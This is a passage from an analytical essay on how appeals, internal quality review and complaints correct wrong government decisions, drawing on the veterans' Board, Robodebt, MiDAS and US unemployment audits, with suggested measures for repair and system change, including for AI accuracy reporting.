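The conflict is easy to express. Let e be the share of drafts that contain an error and f the share of those errors that reviewers flag. If they never flag a sound draft:

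Reported accuracy = 1 − e × f

To meet a target t, reviewers can flag at most this share of the errors:

f ≤ (1 − t) ÷ e

If 30% of drafts contain an error and the accuracy target is 92%, reviewers can flag no more than 27% of the errors if the target is to be met. Suppose two teams each review 1,000 such drafts, and the judges correct every error the teams flag.

| | Lenient team | Strict team |
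|---|---|---|
| Drafts with an error | 300 | 300 |
| Errors flagged and corrected | 60 | 270 |
| Reported accuracy | 94% | 73% |
| Accuracy of the decisions sent out | 76% | 97% |

A review team that does its job better reports a worse accuracy figure, which gives it an incentive to find fewer errors. Platforms have a similar incentive to grant fewer appeals, because doing so makes their accuracy appear to rise. In internal review, though, the incentive affects errors that the organisation could fix before they harm anyone.

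The Board's count was originally stricter. In 2002 the GAO found that it understated accuracy because it included flaws, such as formatting errors, that would not lead to a remand. GAO's *VA Disability Benefits* (2005) reports that the Board then took steps to correct how it selected decisions and calculated the rate. Leaving out trivial errors was sensible, but by 2010 the VA's general counsel was questioning how the reported accuracy could be so high when the court sent back so many cases.

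The published rate also seemed unaffected by pressure on the judges. The Board decided 62% more cases in 2018 than in 2017 and still reported 94% accuracy. Judges had to decide 25–30 cases a week, many with thousands of pages of exhibits. One told the researchers, "I could have integrity here or I could stay employed." Quality may have held up, but a good measure should show whether it did.

Ames, Handan-Nader and colleagues, in *Due Process and Mass Adjudication*, go further and argue that the Board used the programme to placate Congress with an appearance of accuracy. Ames had run the review office, so he knew the programme first-hand. But motives are harder to establish than incentives, and the incentive would have been enough to produce these results even if everyone involved meant well.

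One remedy is to give the reviewers who send memoranda no accuracy target and have a separate team measure accuracy from a random sample of the decisions that went out. In the example, that team would report 76% accuracy under the lenient reviewers and 97% under the strict ones, so the Board would gain from finding more errors.

### Designing a review

Mashaw preferred quality assurance to appeals for controlling error, and the Board's failure doesn't refute him, because agencies can organise reviews in many ways. The Administrative Conference of the United States (ACUS), a federal body that advises agencies on procedure, commissioned a report on the options from Ho, Marcus and Gerald Ray, a former Social Security official. ACUS turned the report's lessons into advice in *Quality Assurance Systems in Agency Adjudication* (2021), and the three summarise them in *Improving the Quality of Mass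 Justice* (2022), published in The Regulatory Review. The table compares ACUS's advice with practice at the Board and at the Social Security Administration (SSA).

| | Board of Veterans' Appeals | SSA | ACUS's advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who reviews | Staff attorneys | Appeals Council and hearing judges jointly settle differences of interpretation | Impartial experts with enough time, whose jobs don't depend on the people they review |
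| How cases are picked | Random sample of drafts | Data on errors across all judges; software that checks drafts | Several methods together, such as random samples and targeted selection |
| Which standard applies | "Undebatable" errors | Includes whether reviewing bodies sent decisions back, and why | Both the likely result on appeal and the quality of the reasoning |
| How findings reach the decision-maker | A memorandum, which the judge may ignore | An online tool that shows judges why their decisions came back and links to training | Prompt individual feedback, plus reports to trainers and rule-writers |

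A review can directly correct errors only in the decisions selected for it. In the 2022 fiscal year, the Board's attorneys read 1,779 of about 23,500 decisions in the newer appeals system and found errors in 144. At that rate, about 1,900 decisions contained an error, so the review could directly fix at most 7.6% of them. If, by a stricter standard, the attorneys had caught only one error in six, the review could have fixed no more than about 1.3%, even if the judges had cooperated fully.

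A small random sample measures errors well but corrects few of them, so it can reduce errors across the caseload only if the agency uses the findings to change how people decide other cases. Targeted selection finds more errors per review, but ACUS warns that it can miss problems nobody has thought to look for.

The timing of a review involves a similar trade-off. Reviewing a decision before it is issued can spare the person any harm from an error, but it may interfere with a judge's independence. ACUS suggests that agencies could also review decisions during the period for filing an internal appeal, when they can still correct an error before it takes effect.

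Agencies also disagree about whether to compare their judges. Ray used "heat maps" at the SSA to see whether an error was common to all judges or limited to one, and if it was limited to one, he gave that judge direct feedback. The GAO recommended that the veterans' Board study the consistency of its judges' decisions, but the Board refused, arguing that this could compromise their independence. Curda replied that the purpose was to find misunderstandings of the law, and that some variation is to be expected. Her answer is persuasive, since a judge who has misread a precedent does not benefit if the mistake goes uncorrected. The GAO listed this and its three other recommendations as open in December 2024.

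### Where internal review has worked

The strongest example of internal review is Michigan's re-examination of fraud findings that nobody had appealed. In the pilot audit of unemployment claims, state agencies' own checks corrected wrong monetary denials far more often than the other two kinds of wrong denial. In both programmes, staff could change the decision themselves instead of advising someone else. Internal review also did best on wrong wage figures and faulty rules, which a reviewer can recognise without second-guessing a colleague's judgment.

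Evidence for subtler methods is thinner. The SSA has a tool that checks draft decisions for more than 30 types of possible error. The Regulatory Review says such software could let an agency examine every decision instead of a small sample, but gives no estimate of how many mistakes the tool has prevented. The SSA could find out by using the tool on a random half of drafts and comparing how many from each half come back on appeal.

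The Board appears to have had one success of its own in reducing errors. Decisions on issues outside its authority made up about 20% of the errors its attorneys found in the newer appeals system in 2020 and 2021, but only 4% in 2022. Given the total number of errors, those shares imply that such decisions fell from more than 40 a year to about seven. Officials didn't know what had caused the fall, so they couldn't repeat whatever had worked.

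### Reporting the accuracy of an AI system

A company that reports the accuracy of its own AI system has the same conflict of interest as the Board. Agarwal and colleagues also point out that the people who measure automated moderation share a rulebook, a training process and tools with the system they are measuring. If developers tune the system on the cases used to audit it, the measured accuracy will rise faster than the real accuracy. Auditors therefore need cases that the developers have never seen.

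The Board study was possible because the attorneys and the court had both judged thousands of the same decisions. With 100,000 decisions a year, 5% reviewed and 8% appealed, about 400 would be both reviewed and appealed. A platform that audits 2,000 of a million removals, with 0.8% appealed, would have only about 16. Agarwal and colleagues consider the overlap in content moderation generally too small for such comparisons.

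A company can create the overlap deliberately by sending outside experts a random sample of the outputs its own reviewers have cleared. If the Board had done this with a sample that included decisions no veteran appealed, it would not have had to wait years for the court to find out how much its attorneys were missing.

The reviewers' standard for what counts as an error matters as much to the accuracy figure as the sample does. A company that counts only blatant errors should say so next to the figure, and it should report errors in refusals separately from errors in approvals. If most outputs are easy approvals, overall accuracy could be 95% even when accuracy among refusals is much lower.

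The company should also record what happened to each error its reviewers found. At the Board, nobody knew how many of the flagged drafts the judges had corrected. One official calculated the accuracy rate, and nobody checked the calculation. The Board had also lost the original error data for two of the four years the GAO examined. A developer can easily tell from an AI system's logs whether a flagged output changed before it took effect, as long as it keeps the original output, the reviewer's finding and the final decision together.

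## Whether a reversal repairs the harm and changes the system

A person who wins an appeal may still be waiting for her money a year later, and the software that refused her may be making the same error in other cases. The correction share shows whether an organisation carried out a reversal, but not how much of the loss the person recovered or whether the fault is still there.

### Measures of repair

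Four measures follow one person after a successful challenge:

- *Share carried out* = reversals carried out ÷ wrong decisions reversed. This is k in the formula for the correction share.
- *Time to repair* = the time from the day the wrong decision took effect to the day the person has the money, the treatment or the account back.
- *Share of the loss restored* = amount returned ÷ amount lost.
- *Repeat error* = people who receive another wrong decision on the same ground within a year ÷ people whose first one was corrected.

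An average time to repair is misleading if it leaves out people whose cases were never repaired. Suppose an agency makes 100 wrong decisions, repairs 40 within three months and 20 more within a year, and never repairs the other 40. The median time among repaired cases is under three months. It is more informative to report that the agency repaired 40% of the wrong decisions within three months and 60% within a year.

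The amount lost is harder to establish, because nobody records what a wrongly refused person would have received. Woodbury and Vroman estimated it for unemployment benefits in South Carolina, using a full year of payments to correctly paid claimants. They modelled how payments varied with claimants' characteristics, then applied the model to people the state had wrongly refused. People refused because of their earnings record had lost just under 80% of what a typical correctly paid claimant received, while those refused over how they left their job had lost about 55%. Assuming that everyone lost a typical claimant's full payments would therefore have overstated the loss.

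### What happens after auditors find a wrong denial

The US audit of unemployment denials also records what states did after investigators found a denial to be wrong. The table shows O'Rourke's figures for 2023, converted to shares of the wrong denials.

| | Monetary | Separation | Nonseparation |
|---|---|---|---|
| The claimant was paid | 66% | 42% | 48% |
| No payment was due | 17% | 34% | 39% |
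| The state could not act | 17% | 23% | 12% |

These claimants were in a better position than most because an investigator had already established the error. Even so, fewer than half of the wrong separation and nonseparation denials led to a payment.

The middle row combines two groups. Some claimants were ineligible for another reason, so the wrong denial cost them nothing. Others had not claimed the weeks in question. An unemployed worker has to file a claim every week, and someone who has just been refused may see no point in continuing. If she is wrongly denied ten weeks of benefits at $400 a week but files for only two of them, winning her appeal gets her $800 of the $4,000, or 20%, yet the agency's records would show that the reversal was fully carried out. In Massachusetts, unclaimed weeks seem to explain roughly a quarter of the separation cases in which no payment was due. O'Rourke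 recommends telling people to keep filing while they appeal, which costs an agency almost nothing.

The last row is mostly cases that the state could no longer reopen. Under finality rules, a decision becomes fixed after a certain time, even if the agency later learns it was wrong. The U.S. Department of Labor's *UI Benefit Accuracy Measurement Fact Sheet* has a code for underpayments of this kind, "technically proper due to finality rules". If the audit's rates held for all denials in 2023, states would have been unable to correct about 117,000 wrong denials.

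Such rules prevented Georgia from correcting about three-quarters of its improper monetary denials. Improper denials made up 34.81% of all denials, and those the state could not pay made up 26.63%. O'Rourke writes that the state could not pay more than a quarter of its improper denials, but the 26.63% is a share of all denials. The sample contained only about 50 improper denials, so the exact share that Georgia could not correct is uncertain.

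A finality rule protects people from having old awards reopened. A state could keep that protection and still allow corrections in the claimant's favour.

### Measures of system change

Three further measures show whether an organisation learned anything from losing:

- *Time to fix* = the time from the first successful challenge on a particular ground to the day the organisation stops making that error.
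- *Reach* = unchallenged wrong decisions that the organisation corrected on its own initiative ÷ all unchallenged wrong decisions with the same fault.
- *Change in the error rate*, measured by random audits before and after the fix, with the same reference standard.

O'Rourke reports a ruling that New Mexico had wrongly denied benefits to 18 workers because its computer system extended a fraud penalty beyond the one-year legal limit. Paying those 18 would complete the repair for them. If the system had treated another 200 people the same way and the agency found and paid 150 of them, the agency's reach would be 75%.

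To measure how long a fault takes to fix, an organisation has to record why each decision was reversed. A high reversal rate does not by itself improve the system. In 2022 California's Legislative Analyst's Office found that appeals overturned half of the contested unemployment decisions, about twice the rate in other states. The 2023 audit still found 23% of California's separation denials to be wrong, against 11% nationally.

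### Robodebt: losing appeals without changing the system

Australia's Robodebt scheme took a person's yearly income from tax records, spread it evenly over the year and used the result to issue debt notices automatically. Suppose someone earned A$26,000 in six months and then claimed benefits for the other six. Averaging would show A$1,000 in every fortnight, including those when the person earned nothing, and so produce a false debt. Michigan's agency had made the same kind of mistake when it averaged wages over a quarter.

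People who contested these debts often won. A Royal Commission later counted 431 cases, going back to 2016, in which the Administrative Appeals Tribunal was not satisfied that an averaged debt was accurate, according to The Canberra Times' *Like reading your own obituary*. (In the Department of Social Services' *Questions on the Robodebt Royal Commission*, a minister in a later government put the number at 424.) In another 114 cases the tribunal accepted averaging. On 8 March 2017 a tribunal member, Professor Terry Carney, issued the first of five decisions explaining why the debts were unlawful. The government did not appeal against these decisions or change its policy. The tribunal did not publish rulings at this level, so other people with averaged debts were unlikely to hear of them.

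The rulings did not necessarily reach the right people inside the government either. The New Daily's *Official never read key robodebt ruling* (2023) reports that the manager of the appeals branch told the Royal Commission she had not read the central decision. She said that a branch of 400 people could not read all 13,000 decisions the tribunal made each year. That is about 33 per person. The staff had other work, but a database field recording why each debt failed would have been enough to reveal this pattern without anyone reading every ruling closely.

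The government did not announce until November 2019 that it would stop raising debts solely on averaged income, according to a summary of the Robodebt Royal Commission's report. That was 32 months after Carney's first ruling and about three years or more after the first tribunal losses. The scheme wrongly recovered more than A$750 million from 381,000 people. If it had reached them at an even pace over the four years to November 2019, it would have reached about 250,000 of them after Carney's first ruling.

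About one tribunal case succeeded for every 880 people who wrongly lost money. Even if the department had obeyed all 431 rulings immediately (k = 100%), the scheme would have continued unchanged for everyone else.

The eventual correction reached far more people because in 2020 the government decided to reduce every debt based wholly or partly on averaging to zero, whether or not anyone had contested it. Compensation took much longer. On 23 June 2026 a Federal Court judge approved A$475 million for about 125,000 registered claimants, an average of A$3,800 each, on top of an earlier settlement of A$112 million (SBS News' *Robodebt victims share in millions as Australia's largest-ever class action settlement approved* (2026)). People had to register for the new payment, so some of those affected may have missed it.

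Tax and benefit rules can also reduce how much compensation a person keeps. If compensation counted as income and cut someone's benefits by 50 cents for each dollar, a payment of A$3,800 would leave them A$1,900 better off. AAP's *Compensation payouts to robodebt victims to be tax free* describes the government's plan to exempt the payments from tax and income tests. Parliament passed the bill in September 2026 (OPAX, *Knox Class Action (Facilitation) Bill 2026*, 2026).

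### MiDAS: a faster fix and a wider review

Michigan's unemployment agency stopped its automated fraud findings much sooner. The earliest findings it later reviewed date from October 2013, and the practice ended in August 2015, so the time to fix was at most about 22 months. The agency also reviewed findings that nobody had appealed, a rare example of wide reach.

| | Robodebt | MiDAS |
|---|---|---|
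| Automated practice stopped | November 2019 | August 2015 |
| People who had not challenged | All averaged debts reduced to zero, from 2020 | 62,784 findings re-examined by 2017 and about 44,000 reversed |
| Later compensation | A$112 million, then A$475 million approved in 2026 | $20 million settlement announced in 2022 |
| Who could receive it | About 125,000 registered claimants in the 2026 settlement | People from whom the agency first took money on or after 9 March 2015 |

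The review came late for many people. Someone accused in the autumn of 2013 could have waited more than three years. Compensation came even later and reached fewer people. O'Rourke cites a January 2024 newspaper report that thousands of people would receive cheques for $1,600.

The change in the error rate is harder to establish. O'Rourke repeats the widely quoted figure that MiDAS was wrong 93% of the time, which is higher than even the review's 85% reversal rate for fully automated findings. Staff now check every case, but the review also reversed many findings that an investigator had handled, so human checks may not have solved the problem. The agency could find out by re-examining a random sample of its newer findings under the standard it used to review the old ones.

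Michigan also comes closest to being a case in which challenges corrected an automated system. But the agency had already adopted its main reforms when it committed to them in the 2017 lawsuit settlement, so the settlement may have done more to preserve the reforms than to cause them. Clear examples of ordinary appeals or complaints leading an organisation to correct its software are hard to find.

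In October 2026 the Australian government invited more than 50,000 people to apply for compensation for unlawful benefit suspensions, according to Cedar News' *50,000 people could get compensation for unlawful Centrelink suspensions* (2026). The brief report does not explain what prompted the offer or whether software had imposed the suspensions. The invitation may reach many people who never complained, but they will still have to apply.

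### Complaints to an ombudsman

Complaints could in principle change a system more than appeals do, because an ombudsman can examine the rule or software behind a group of complaints. The usual statistics are the *uphold rate*, which is the share of investigated complaints in which the ombudsman finds fault, and the *compliance rate*, which is the share of recommendations that the organisation carries out. Neither rate measures how much complaints change the system.

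Suppose an ombudsman receives 1,000 complaints about a benefits agency, investigates 300 and upholds 120. The uphold rate is 40% of the complaints investigated but 12% of those received. The ombudsman then makes 100 recommendations. The agency accepts 95 and carries out 60, so a report that counted acceptance as compliance would show a compliance rate of 95% instead of 60%.

An upheld complaint does not always mean the decision was wrong. The fault might be a rude letter or a six-month delay, and the decision itself might be right. An ombudsman's figures are more useful if they separate faults in the decision from faults in the service, and if someone later checks whether the agency did what it agreed to do.

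It is easy for a government to accept recommendations. The Australian Government accepted all 56 from the Robodebt Royal Commission, some of them only "in principle". It also conceded that checks and balances should have stopped Robodebt long before the Federal Court found it unlawful. The Ombudsman was one of those checks, but neither the Ombudsman's office nor the tribunal effectively hindered the scheme, according to the text of the Royal Commission's report reprinted in the Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023).

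The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Learning from merits review* now urges every agency whose decisions go to the tribunal to take a "strategic and learning-based approach" to the rulings. Evaluators could measure whether agencies follow this advice by how long they take to fix a fault and how many other affected cases they correct. If an ombudsman upholds 60 complaints about one software fault and the agency then corrects another 5,000 cases, the uphold rate includes only the 60.

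### Inquiries from members of Congress

Members of the US Congress run something like a complaints service, in which their staff write to agencies for constituents whose cases are stuck or have gone badly. *Congressional Intervention in Agency Adjudication* (Gailmard, Ho and Krass, 2025) examines nearly two million appeals filed between 2003 and 2017 with the Board of Veterans' Appeals, where human judges decided the cases. Congress had inquired about 45,266 of them, or just over 2%.

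The Board normally hears appeals in order, but it can move one up the queue for reasons such as serious illness, financial hardship or advanced age. It moved up nearly 25% of appeals with an inquiry and 3.8% of those without one. This difference greatly exaggerates the effect of an inquiry. The first inquiry came on average almost four years after the appeal began, and the Board is more likely to move up appeals that have waited longer, even without an inquiry. Veterans with inquiries were also more likely to have a lawyer or a recognised reason for priority.

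To make a fairer comparison, Gailmard and colleagues paired each appeal that had a congressional inquiry with a similar one that did not. Both came from the same regional office and were filed within a month of each other. The veterans had the same age, sex, period of service and type of representative. The second appeal also had to be undecided when Congress asked about the first. This produced 5,245 pairs.

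| | With an inquiry | Without an inquiry |
|---|---|---|
| Moved up the queue | 12.4% | 6.6% |
| At least one issue granted or sent back for more work | 68.6% | 63.2% |
| At least one issue granted | 27.1% | 23.8% |

The gap in priority shrank from about 21 percentage points to about 6. Appeals with an inquiry also got a final decision 158 days sooner on average.

Matching cannot remove differences that the records don't show. A veteran persistent enough to contact Congress may also be better at collecting medical evidence, which could explain some of the extra grants. Gailmard and colleagues acknowledge this limit but argue that much of the variation in inquiries comes from how congressional offices work and has little to do with the merits of the cases.

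How an inquiry influences the Board also matters. A letter with information about a veteran's age or an overlooked injury may help the Board reach the right answer, and appeals with an inquiry did have more issues on record. But inquiries were also associated with faster treatment when the Board had recorded none of the standard reasons for priority, which suggests that pressure or attention mattered too. Nobody re-examined the decisions against a reference standard, so the extra grants could be corrected errors or favours.

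Because the Board has a limited number of judges, moving one veteran's delayed appeal forward pushes others back, which offsets much of the benefit.

Inquiries showed little sign of improving the system through legislation. One theory is that complaints work like a fire alarm, alerting Congress to where an agency is failing. If so, members who handle many veterans' cases might do more for veterans in their votes and bills. In the 2009–2010 Congress, districts whose member had a top rating from a veterans' group produced a median of 12.5 inquiries, compared with 13 in the other districts. These figures don't support the theory, though votes and bills are a crude measure of what members learn.

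### Did the complaint cause the fix?

Gailmard and colleagues want agencies to treat each inquiry as a possible sign of a wider fault. If inquiries show that elderly veterans are missing out on priority, for example, the Board should improve its automatic flagging of age. The Board's records system did not automatically flag veterans aged 75 or over until about 2018, when a new system, Caseflow, began to do so. Complaints ought to produce fixes like this one, but the Board was replacing its old tracking system anyway, and the study does not attribute the change to the inquiries.

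The same doubt applies to Robodebt, which had faced years of public criticism as well as tribunal losses and litigation by the time it stopped. To judge whether complaints are useful, an organisation therefore has to find out whether the complaint led to the fix and whether the fix reduced errors.

A change log that names the complaints behind each software update provides some evidence that complaints lead to fixes, and it is easy to collect. It isn't conclusive, because staff may cite a complaint to justify a change they had already planned. Since engineers can't fix everything at once, a stronger test is to choose at random which complaints to forward to them. Suppose complaints reveal 40 recurring faults of similar seriousness. The organisation sends a random 20 straight to the engineers with the complaints attached and leaves the other 20 to its normal monitoring for three months. If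 the engineers fix 15 of the first group in that time and 5 of the second, forwarding the complaints probably made the difference. Faults that could cause someone to lose a home or medical treatment should stay out of the experiment and go to the engineers immediately.

For the second question, comparing error rates before and after is not enough. Complaints tend to peak when a system is performing unusually badly, and some of the later improvement would have happened anyway. The national rate of wrong monetary denials in unemployment insurance fell from 17.68% in 2020 to 8.54% in 2022. A state that had repaired its software in 2021 and then saw its error rate halve would have done no better than the country as a whole. A comparison group helps to remove such trends:

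Effect of the fix = change in the error rate where the fix was made − change over the same period elsewhere

If errors fall from 12% to 6% in the offices that received the new software and from 11% to 9% in the others, the software's estimated effect is a drop of four percentage points, because errors also fell by two points in the offices without it. This estimate is valid only if both groups would otherwise have followed the same trend. It is more convincing if the organisation chooses at random which offices get the software first.

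New Mexico's rate of wrong monetary denials fell from 52.63% in 2019 to 15.81% in 2023. With about 150 audited cases a year, sampling error could explain only about ten percentage points of that fall, so most of the improvement was probably real. But the audit figures do not show whether it came from appeals, new procedures or a different mix of claims.

An organisation can run the old and new versions of its software on the same cases, a test that is rarely possible with human officials. Suppose 8% of decisions were wrong in March, before the fix, and 5% in September, after it. If auditors find that the old version would have got 6% of September's cases wrong, the fix accounts for one percentage point of the improvement and changes in the cases account for the other two.
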